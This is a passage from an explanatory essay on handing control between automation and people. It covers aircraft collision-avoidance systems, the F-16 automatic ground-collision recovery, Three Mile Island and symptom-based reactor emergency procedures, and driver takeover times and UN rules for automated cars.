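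An airline can relax the limits until pilots find them credible, or monitor flight data and speak to crews who break them. The second remedy works only if managers do not punish crews for the delay and extra fuel use that a go-around causes. With TCAS, manufacturers can also automate the first maneuver instead of leaving it to the pilot.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

In most airliners, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the TCAS order by hand. Airbus has developed an autopilot that follows the order itself, though the pilot can disconnect it at any time. 50SkyShades reports that Airbus did this partly because it was concerned pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Starting the maneuver immediately instead of after five seconds adds about 125 feet of vertical distance at the standard rate of climb. Using the autopilot also avoids relying on a startled pilot's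 first movement.

Automatic execution does not fully resolve conflicts between the pilot's judgment and the machine's orders. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, it increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's height. Pilots may have taken over when they realized they were climbing towards the aircraft they were meant to avoid. These orders look the most wrong from the cockpit, so pilots are most tempted to override them.

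### The F-16's automatic recovery

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots were concentrating on a target or had lost track of which way was up. Others had passed out in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014.

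The system compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a stored terrain map to calculate whether a recovery would still clear the ground. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*, then returns control to the pilot.

The automatic system can act this late only because it doesn't have to wait for a pilot to react. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 485 knots over flat ground loses about 410 feet every second. If rolling level takes one second and the pull-up uses another 700 feet, the recovery has to begin at about 1,100 feet. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to respond would have to sound at about 3,150 feet. A pilot who planned to pull out of a practice attack at 2,000 feet would hear that warning on every dive and soon learn to ignore it, but would never trigger the automatic recovery.

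The designers treated needless activations as a serious fault, since a sudden 5 *g* pull could spoil an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for most of its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The designers therefore have to make it activate as late as possible, so that it doesn't take control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, while leaving enough margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's measured position.

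Lockheed Martin now credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 and 11. One student lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun the recovery when he came round and pulled harder himself. Popular Science describes two more pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one flight, the system took over at about 2,600 feet.

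These saves are stronger evidence than the parachute figures, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive. Some of the other saves are less certain, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The count also leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents is an estimate, not a measured result.

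### Missing data and the pilot's override

TCAS gives no orders below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where a descent could cause a crash and aircraft near an airport often pass close together. In January 2025 a regional jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The jet's crew had received a traffic warning about 20 seconds earlier, but the system could not issue an order at that height, so they had to find the helicopter themselves at night.

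The system also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil. Neither crew received a warning, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

Aircraft with a transponder but no working TCAS are a smaller problem. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS out of action on 1.4 per cent and set to give warnings without orders on another 0.6 per cent. The other aircraft's TCAS can still detect these flights and order its own crew to avoid them. But that crew must then create all the vertical distance alone, and judging by the radar figures, many crews seem to respond too weakly to do so.

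Wrong data is harder to guard against than missing data. TCAS relies on the height the other aircraft reports, so a large error can make it order the pilot to fly towards that aircraft. Auto GCAS can avoid only the ground in its map. The 737 MAX showed how dangerous an automatic manoeuvre can be when it is based on a false reading. AVweb reports a warning from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee that autopilots in small aircraft can hide faulty sensor inputs, and that some do not compare the aircraft's position with the terrain. The committee wants pilots to know how to disconnect them quickly.

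Pilots therefore have good reason to keep an override, but it is useful only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 10,000 orders are wrong and that pilots override 1,000, including all 10 wrong ones. They would prevent 10 errors but also override 990 correct orders. Some of those 990 overrides will do no harm, because most encounters would have ended safely anyway, but any of them could send an aircraft the same way as the one it is trying to avoid.

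That kind of disagreement is less likely in the F-16 because its system triggers late. Pilots can override the recovery, but a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before the recovery begins.

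## Nuclear control rooms: procedures that start without a diagnosis

Pilots who override a correct collision-avoidance order usually avoid a collision anyway, but when operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, overrode a correct automatic response, about half the reactor core melted. On 28 March 1979 an automatic system began pumping water into the reactor, which was losing it, and the operators cut the flow because they thought the reactor had too much. Little radiation escaped, but the accident changed how the nuclear industry writes emergency procedures.

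### Three Mile Island

In a pressurised-water reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The water in the core stays liquid because it is under very high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, controls that pressure.

At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down within seconds. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling to be safe, because its fuel keeps producing heat. The fuel gives off about 6 per cent of full power at first and a little over 1 per cent an hour later, which is more than 30 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

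As the pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the valve no longer had the electric power that opened it. About two minutes after the shutdown, the pressure had fallen so far that the emergency pumps started automatically.

The operators were watching the water level rise in the pressuriser. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The operators assumed that a high level in the pressuriser meant that water covered the core. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into the pressuriser. The operators had also learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the steam in it cushions changes in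 pressure. They stopped one emergency pump and throttled the other.

In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its coolant. The valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had someone close a backup valve. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

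The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the reactor was at low power and the crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, then proposed that operators leave the emergency pumps running until pressure and temperature showed that the coolant was safely below its boiling point. An operator could follow this rule without knowing where the water was going, or even that there was a leak. The company had not sent the instruction to its customers when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

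### Why the procedures changed

Emergency procedures at the time were "event-based". Each covered one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe, so the crew had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know they had a coolant leak, so even a good procedure for one would have been of little use to them.

Event-based procedures also work badly when several faults occur at once. At Three Mile Island, one valve was stuck, and valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators were also closed, which the operators took eight minutes to discover. Covering ten possible faults singly, in pairs and in threes would take 175 procedures (10 + 45 + 120), which is more than anyone will write and too many for a crew to find the right one in time.

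"Symptom-based" procedures start from what the instruments show. American plants adopted them after the accident. Westinghouse, which designed many of the country's reactors, completed the first revision of its guidelines in 1983 and the second in 2005, according to its *Procedures Development and Maintenance*. EDF Energy uses the name "State Oriented Approach" for procedures based on the state of the plant.

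*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the changes, accepted that the new approach could work in theory, but warned that operators could still choose the wrong response because very different accidents can produce similar symptoms.

### From the shutdown to the right procedure

In the Westinghouse guidelines, every emergency shutdown starts with the same procedure. The crew make four checks from memory:

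- The reactor has shut down.
- The turbine has stopped.
- The emergency electrical supply is working.
- The emergency pumps have started, if the plant needs them.

A supervisor then reads the written steps aloud while two operators check the instruments and work the controls. Each step gives the expected result and, beside it, what to do if the crew don't get it. After confirming that the automatic systems have worked, the crew answer a series of questions that direct them to other procedures.

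| What the crew look for | Where it sends them |
|---|---|
| A steam generator losing pressure out of control | Isolate that steam generator |
| Radiation in the steam system | Steam-generator tube rupture |
| Radiation, pressure or water in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor | Loss of coolant |
| Radiation in the auxiliary building next door | Leak outside the containment |

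The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes this as diagnosing the situation by following a predefined logic. The crew take the most urgent actions first, then make a diagnosis by answering small questions about instrument readings.

The answers may still be wrong, so another member of the crew, the shift technical adviser, separately monitors six "critical safety functions". These are listed in order of priority:

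1. The nuclear chain reaction has stopped.
2. The core has enough cooling.
3. The steam generators can carry away the heat.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress from cold and pressure.
5. The containment is sound.
6. The reactor has the right amount of coolant.

Each function has a short decision tree that ends in a colour. Red means the crew must leave whatever procedure they are in and restore that function at once. Orange means they should act promptly once the adviser has checked that nothing else is red. Yellow leaves the decision to the crew, and green means the function is satisfactory. The crew always deals with red functions before orange ones, and takes functions of the same colour in the order they are listed.

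This monitoring works even when no one knows what has happened. The tree for core cooling uses temperatures at the top of the core instead of the water level in the pressuriser, so it would probably have alerted the operators at Three Mile Island even while they misunderstood the accident.

### Working through a tube rupture

A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. If one breaks, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system, which is at less than half the pressure and has relief valves that open to the outside air. The crew would deal with it roughly as follows:

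1. Falling pressure shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency pumps. The crew make their four checks.
2. They find radiation in the steam system and move to the tube-rupture procedure.
3. They identify the damaged steam generator, usually by its rising water level or its radiation, and isolate it.
4. They use the other steam generators to cool the reactor to a temperature given in a table.
5. They lower the pressure in the reactor until it matches the pressure in the damaged steam generator, which almost stops the leak.
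6. They stop the emergency pumps, provided that the coolant is well below boiling, the steam generators can remove the heat, the pressure is stable or rising, and the pressuriser holds enough water.

The last step, stopping the pumps, is the action that ruined the reactor at Three Mile Island. The operators there did it based on one reading, whereas the modern procedure requires four conditions. A rule never to stop the pumps would not work, because they would keep forcing water through the broken tube until the damaged steam generator overflowed. In a made-up example, a leak of 400 gallons a minute would fill 20,000 gallons of free space in 50 minutes.

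A real tube rupture at the Ginna plant in New York State in 1982 showed both dangers. The crew opened a pressuriser relief valve to lower the pressure, and it stuck open. The same had happened at Three Mile Island, but this time the crew promptly closed the backup valve. However, they left the emergency pumps on for over an hour, and a safety valve on the damaged steam generator opened several times and released radioactive steam.

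A symptom-based procedure is simple in two of the four senses set out at the start, because it has a clear trigger and the crew can begin it without a diagnosis. But it is also long and has many branches. A crew can lose their place, take a wrong branch or reach a question before plant conditions have developed enough for them to answer it.

### What 38 simulated emergencies showed

Some engineers believed that operators with such procedures only had to follow them. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested this with crews from two American plants. The researchers designed two emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five members, faced these emergencies in a training simulator, and the researchers analysed 38 cases.

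| Emergency | What went wrong | Gap in the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, first version | Reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe in the auxiliary building | A step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how |
| Leak, second version | The same leak spread into another cooling system | The relevant procedure existed, but eight of nine crews had no route to it |
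| Lost water supply, first version | The steam generators lost their water supply, and a relief valve leaked | Crews had to judge whether conditions were bad enough to start the emergency pumps |
| Lost water supply, second version | The same, but crews restored the supply | The next procedure included steps that would cut it off again |

In the second version of the leak, the crews could reach the relevant procedure only if they found radiation in the auxiliary building when they came to a particular step. Six crews reached that step before any radiation had appeared and had no reason under the rules to go back. Two others had already moved to a different procedure.

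One crew's handling of the first version shows how slowly such an emergency can unfold.

| Minutes after shutdown | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| 4 | An operator noticed that the leak seemed to be going into a tank inside the containment |
| 16 | Step 24 sent them to the loss-of-coolant procedure |
| 29 | They reached the instruction to find and isolate the leak |
| 34 to 36 | They closed valves on the pump seals, but the pressure kept falling |
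| 39 | They checked the alarm printout and found an early alarm they had missed |
| 41 | An operator suggested that water was leaking backwards through valves in the low-pressure system |
| 45 | The shift supervisor went to call the duty manager about isolating it |

The crew's first theory was wrong, but testing it carried little risk. Before closing the valves, they considered what harm this could do. Other crews made similar checks before acting outside the procedures, including whether they could undo the action. Pilots who shut down a working engine too early skip this precaution.

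The crews also had to interpret the steps they did have. In one step, meant to detect a leaking steam generator, they had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". If they answered "no", they had to return to the beginning of the procedure. In six of the 11 crews that faced the first version of the leak, the pressure was falling because the crew were cooling the reactor. Five of those six answered "yes" because they could explain the fall and saw no sign of a leak. One crew discussed it for two and a half minutes. In the second version of the leak, two crews noticed that the procedures were sending them in a loop and found a way out.

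In the first version of the leak, eight of the 11 crews reached an explanation that covered all the symptoms. Three of those eight had started with an unlikely theory, and each time someone other than the person who proposed it suggested the better one. In the second version, five of the nine crews realised early that this was no ordinary leak, although no step in the procedures called for checking for missing symptoms. They noticed that pressure and humidity in the containment were rising less than they should have.

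In every emergency, however, at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, failed to find and deal with the source of the trouble. When the relief valve leaked, most crews did not realise that they were free to start the emergency pumps, and waited for a clearer instruction. Two crews decided against starting the pumps because they blamed the falling readings on their own cooling of the reactor, when the relief valve was in fact leaking. Trained crews could still make this mistake fifteen years after Three Mile Island, although the plant stayed safe in all 38 cases.

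### How much judgement the procedures need

Roth and colleagues considered three ways to read these results. The first is that procedures should cover every situation, so the ones in the study needed rewriting. The second is that the crews' detective work was unnecessary, because the procedures would eventually have prevented serious damage to the core without it. The third is that using any procedure requires judgement, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. They favour the third but concede that their results alone do not prove it.

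Rewriting the procedure would help with the instruction that did not explain how to find a leak. It would help less for the crews who reached a step too early, because the order of events in an accident depends on the size of the leak and how fast the crew works.

The crews who misunderstood the emergency also kept the plant safe, as a good fallback should allow, so the argument that judgement was unnecessary is stronger than it first appears. But the argument fails in the second version of the lost water supply, where following every step would have cut off the cooling that the crew had just restored. The guideline writers knew about this problem, and their background document tells operators to use judgement there.

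The study cannot show how often operators need such judgement, because the researchers chose emergencies that required it. No comparison group followed the steps literally, so nobody knows how much worse such crews would have done. With one failure among 11 crews, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Still, the study is good evidence that crews following a detailed procedure need to understand what each step is for, and that most can use that understanding well when they have time.

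Having several people also helped. In some crews, part of the team continued with the procedure while the rest looked for the leak.

### When software keeps track of the steps

Software can help crews follow a long procedure by displaying the current step beside the relevant readings, marking their place and reminding them of conditions to keep watching. Westinghouse designed a computer display for the safety-function trees, which crews had been working through on paper.

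In a 1995 study for the NRC, Sharolyn Converse compared computerised and paper procedures. Eight pairs of licensed operators ran a scaled-down model of a pressurised-water reactor, using the computer for one accident and paper for another. They made half as many errors with the computer, but took longer to begin the procedure. Their ratings of mental workload did not differ consistently between the two. With only eight pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Fewer errors justify a slower start in an emergency that lasts an hour, but might not in one that lasts a minute.

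Software also changes how a crew works together. A supervisor using paper procedures has to ask the operators for each reading, so everyone hears where the crew is in the procedure. Emilie Roth and John O'Hara observed crews at a plant that was introducing computerised procedures. They found in 2002 that supervisors could get many readings from the screen, which gave the operators more time to watch the plant, but crew members had to make a deliberate effort to keep one another informed.

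If a program answers the procedure's questions itself, crews need to see the readings behind each answer and be able to reject it. The program would need a numerical definition of "stable or increasing", and most such definitions would exclude a falling pressure. With one of those definitions, it would have sent five crews back to the beginning when they had good reason to go on. A program that relied on the misleading lamp circuit at Three Mile Island would have reported the relief valve closed.

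Better alarms may help crews notice trouble sooner. In the first version of the leak, six of the 11 crews missed the alarm from the low-pressure system because it came just before the shutdown set off many others. Four of those six identified the problem only after a call from the auxiliary building. By then the pipe had burst and nobody could stop the leak.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people into four equal groups and gave them three faults to handle on a simulated chemical plant. The first group had paper procedures and every alarm. The second had paper procedures and a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had advice from an AI system. Each group had one more aid than the one before, so comparing neighbouring groups shows what that aid adds. In the hardest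 task, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

The researchers also looked for early signs that an operator would fail, using only what a plant's computers already record, such as how quickly someone reacts, how many procedures they open and whether they silence alarms. Some of these measures helped predict failure. A control room could use them to offer help before an operator asks, without fitting anyone with sensors.

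Most of the participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, so the results may not apply to licensed reactor crews. On-screen guidance probably helps a beginner more than someone who has rehearsed the procedure for years. The participants also worked without a crew, so the experiment cannot show whether software leaves colleagues out of touch with one another. The researchers graded overall performance partly by comparing participants' recovery times, rating the fastest quarter "optimal", so the grades do not show how many participants would have met a real plant's standard.

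### Why reactor crews can afford long procedures

The crew that found the early alarm in the printout took about 16 minutes to reach step 24, or roughly 40 seconds a step. At that pace, the pilots of Flight 1549 would have completed five steps before they reached the river. The reactor crew also had enough people for one to read the procedure, two to work the controls and others to think about the cause, while a driver alone in a car has neither that much time nor that help.

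Reactor designers create much of this time on purpose. In several European countries, they follow a rule that automatic systems must control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action. These systems provide the fast fallback, and the crew do the slower work of checking them and finding out what went wrong. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically within minutes and were doing the right thing until the operators interfered.

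The difference in available time also limits what each industry can learn from the other's experiments. The NRC acknowledges that much of the basis for its guidance on control-room design comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting. Findings about how people misread a display may transfer well, but a finding that startle impairs a pilot for 30 seconds matters much less in a control room where the crew can spend that time checking that the automatic systems have started.

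## Drivers taking over from automated cars

A car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre in the 30 seconds that a reactor crew can spend on checks. Its driver is usually alone, has no checklist and may have been watching a film when the car signalled the driver to take over.

### Watching constantly or waiting for a request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the car gets something wrong. UN Regulation 171 covers systems of this kind. They assist the driver without completely taking over, so the driver remains responsible.

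At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, for example on a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals them to.

A light and an alarm alert the Level 3 driver to take over, but that driver may have no idea what is happening on the road. The Level 2 driver should already know where the other vehicles are, but has to notice trouble without a request to take over. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this kind of watching for long.

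### From the alert to stable control

A takeover at the car's request goes through several stages, which can overlap.

| Stage | What the driver does | How researchers can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices the light, sound or vibration | Only from what the driver does next |
| Eyes on the road | Looks up from the screen or book | Direction of gaze |
| Hands on the wheel | Takes hold of the controls | Sensors in the wheel and pedals |
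| Understanding | Works out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is | Indirectly, for example from mirror checks |
| Manoeuvre | Brakes, steers or simply drives on | Steering angle and pedal position |
| Stable control | Keeps a steady speed and position in the lane | How much the car weaves afterwards |

Drivers need much less time to take hold of the wheel than to understand the scene, and that time varies less. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on takeovers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed with the traffic situation. They suggest that getting physically ready is mostly reflex. The time drivers take to act deliberately does change with the situation, because they have to understand it first.

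The review therefore measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. This is still an imperfect measure of understanding, because a frightened driver can stamp on the brake without knowing why the car issued the request, and that would count as a quick takeover.

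### How long drivers take

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 results from earlier experiments. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in that time. The averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported a shorter average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars, perhaps because their drivers were testing the cars and watching the road.

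Within an experiment, most drivers take over in close to the average time, but a few take far longer. A car that allows only the average time will not give these slower drivers long enough, just as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds did not allow enough time for slower 737 MAX crews.

A 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues shows what delays a takeover. Drivers had seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h after hearing an alert. Some were talking on the phone and others were doing nothing. The table gives their average takeover times in seconds.

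| Vehicles per kilometre in each lane | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| 20 or more | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Heavy traffic added nearly a second to takeover times in every group, while the phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds and in one case seemed to shorten them. A driver can reach the wheel just as quickly in heavy traffic, so drivers probably spent the extra second working out where the other cars were. Individuals also differed widely. In medium traffic, a younger driver with no task who was one standard deviation slower than average needed about 4.8 seconds.

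A conversation leaves the eyes and hands free, so these results don't show that secondary tasks are harmless. Zhang and colleagues found longer takeover times when people were looking at something else or holding a device. The evidence on age is mixed. In Körber's experiment, older drivers took over about as fast as younger ones, but in another experiment, where everyone was reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

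Practice helps, since people in the meta-analysis took over sooner if they had already done it once in the same experiment. This practice effect also makes the published times somewhat optimistic. People testing an automated car in a laboratory expect it to hand back control, much as Casner's pilots expected the familiar emergencies, whereas an owner may go months without a request to take over.

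### Five seconds or seven

Drivers also take over more slowly when the car gives them more time. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. The first two rows of the table come from the experiment's settings and results, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
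| Distance to the hazard at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
| Average time to the first input | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after the first input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Distance left | 97 m | 137 m |
| Braking needed to stop in that distance | 5.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

With two extra seconds, the average driver spent 0.8 seconds more before acting and still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Stopping then took firm braking instead of emergency braking. (The hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road is about 8 m/s².)

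The extra time matters even more for a driver who wants to change lanes. A car that accelerates sideways for the first half of a lane change and slows its sideways movement for the second half takes

*t = 2 × √(y / a)*

where *y* is the distance between lanes and *a* is the sideways acceleration. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets 1 m/s² as the aim for automated lane changes. At that rate, moving 3.5 metres takes 3.7 seconds. This just fits into the time left to the seven-second drivers, but not into the 2.9 seconds left to the five-second drivers. A short time budget therefore takes away the gentle options and leaves the driver to choose between braking hard and swerving.

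These figures show what an average driver could have done, but not how many drivers braked and how many steered. Average takeover times don't show this either, because takeover time is measured to the driver's first input, whether braking or steering.

Gold and colleagues found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in ten studies with the takeover times measured in them, and found that the recommended budgets left an average of six seconds after the driver's first input. But in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The six seconds may therefore reflect the budgets researchers chose to test more than the time drivers need.

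Giving drivers more time is not always better, since they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In an experiment at 60 km/h, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, so on average drivers did not respond later with 15 seconds than with 11. Liang and colleagues propose that cars should predict how long their driver will need and add a margin. This could work well for a motorway exit, which the car can predict minutes ahead. It would not help when a load falls off a lorry, because the car can't request a takeover before the hazard appears.

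### Braking against steering

At motorway speed, a car needs less distance to steer around an obstacle than to stop in front of it. The figures in the table are for a dry road and a sideways shift of two metres, about enough to clear a stationary car.

| Speed | Stop with hard braking (8 m/s²) | Stop with moderate braking (4 m/s²) | Steer two metres aside (3 m/s² sideways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 35 m | 19 m |
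| 100 km/h | 48 m | 96 m | 32 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 163 m | 42 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to steer aside grows in proportion to speed. Below about 65 km/h, hard braking needs less distance than steering aside.

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h alerts its driver to take over when it is 181 metres, or five seconds, from a stationary vehicle. In heavy traffic the driver acts after 3.5 seconds, with 54 metres left. Hard braking would cut the impact speed to about 75 km/h and remove two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, but it wouldn't prevent the crash. Steering around the vehicle takes only 42 metres, so it could.

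Before swerving, the driver must know that the next lane is empty. Checking the mirror and looking over the shoulder might take a second, during which the car travels another 36 metres, leaving too little road to swerve. A driver who was reading four seconds earlier can therefore swerve in time only by not checking. If there is a car alongside, the driver will hit it, and a clumsy swerve at this speed can also spin the car.

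Braking in the lane is a better fallback than changing lanes for a driver who has only just looked up. The driver doesn't need to know what is in the next lane, and braking gives them more time. Braking also helps when it comes too late to prevent a crash.

Swerving is easier to justify for an automated car that can sense vehicles all around it than for a human driver, who has to turn their head to check. The United Nations regulation lets such a car cross into another lane to avoid a collision only if this is at least as safe as braking and the car has enough information about what is in front of, beside and behind it.

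### When braking in the lane goes wrong

Hard braking transfers some of the danger to the car behind. For example, a second car might be following at 130 km/h, one second (36 metres) behind, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the second hits the first while travelling about 43 km/h faster. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² and the second at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by only nine metres and the cars don't collide.

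Hard braking may also be unnecessary. A Level 3 car may prompt its driver to take over because the exit is coming up, heavy rain has started or the lane markings have disappeared, and none of these requires a stop. A driver who has learned to brake hard at every takeover request would create a hazard on a clear road.

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, and other drivers may not see it even in plain view. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, struck emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Most of the struck vehicles had warning lights or other markings, which an ordinary car stopped in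 the fast lane doesn't have.

A safer default is to stay in the lane and slow down moderately while looking, and to brake hard only for an obstacle ahead. The driver then has to judge only whether there is an obstacle, and can carry on driving if there isn't one.

The car could help with that judgement by showing what it has detected or by recommending an action. Alexander Eriksson and colleagues tested both approaches on 25 people in a driving simulator. One display laid a coloured "carpet" over the road to show whether the next lane was free, and another showed the recommended action with an arrow. Neither display made drivers' first reaction faster, but with both, drivers more often chose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

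The carpet therefore provided some of the benefit without telling the driver what to do. This is an advantage if the car's sensors are wrong, because a driver can compare a coloured lane with the real one but cannot check the reason for an arrow. However, the experiment did not test wrong advice. A car often issues a takeover request because its sensors are working poorly, so its recommendation may be least reliable when the driver most needs one.

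### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves and let the driver look away. They may do this only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

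When the car reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a request for the driver to take over. The table shows what happens if nobody responds and the car stays at 130 km/h until it starts to brake.

| Time from the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own displays |
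| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 m | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 m | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights |
| About 19 seconds | 524 m | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The car keeps driving during the ten seconds. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. A driver who is ready early can take over before the ten seconds are up. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which in this example means at least 524 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

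The ten seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the controlled stop, and a hazard may be less than ten seconds away. However, if the car or its driving system has a severe failure, such as a loss of power or faulty brakes, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin immediately. The manufacturer has to declare which failures will have this effect.

Slowing the car before the driver takes over can give the driver much more time. If a car travelling at 130 km/h brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it covers 261 metres in ten seconds instead of 361, and its speed falls to about 58 km/h. At that speed, the remaining 100 metres take another six seconds. The driver then has 16 seconds instead of ten before reaching the same point, and takes over a slower car.

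The way the car stops addresses some of the dangers of braking in the lane. The car aims not to brake harder than 4 m/s², which in the earlier example left the following driver enough room. It must head for the safest stopping place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, and change lanes to get there if it can and doing so reduces the risk. If it can't, it stops in its own lane. A broken sensor or dense traffic could prevent the lane change, so the car may have to stop in its lane, the more dangerous option, when conditions are already bad. Vehicles without a driver face this problem more often because they have nobody to hand over to.

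Most drivers in the experiments needed less than ten seconds, and the rule allows for those who need longer. A driver who needs 20 seconds will find the car stopped with its hazard lights on. This is much better than in the usual experiment, where a driver who is too slow hits the obstacle.

The regulation also requires more than hands on the wheel as evidence that the driver is ready. If the driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car may hand over control only after it has confirmed that he or she is attentive, for instance looking at the road or the mirrors. Deliberately steering or braking while holding the wheel overrides this check. While the car drives itself, it must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, that the driver has been available in the last 30 seconds. The driver may therefore watch a film but not sleep. None of these measures shows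 whether the driver understands the scene, because a camera can't observe understanding.

### The UN rules in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum used two international agreements. Under one, which has 62 parties, countries can sell approved vehicles to one another without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other.

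The new rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the first agreement's draft regulation, provisionally No. 185, on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of being notified. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

Until then, Regulation 157 remains the main international rule for handing a car back to its driver, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it. It will probably continue alongside the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment, sent for a vote in June, that would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they were already approved under the new one.

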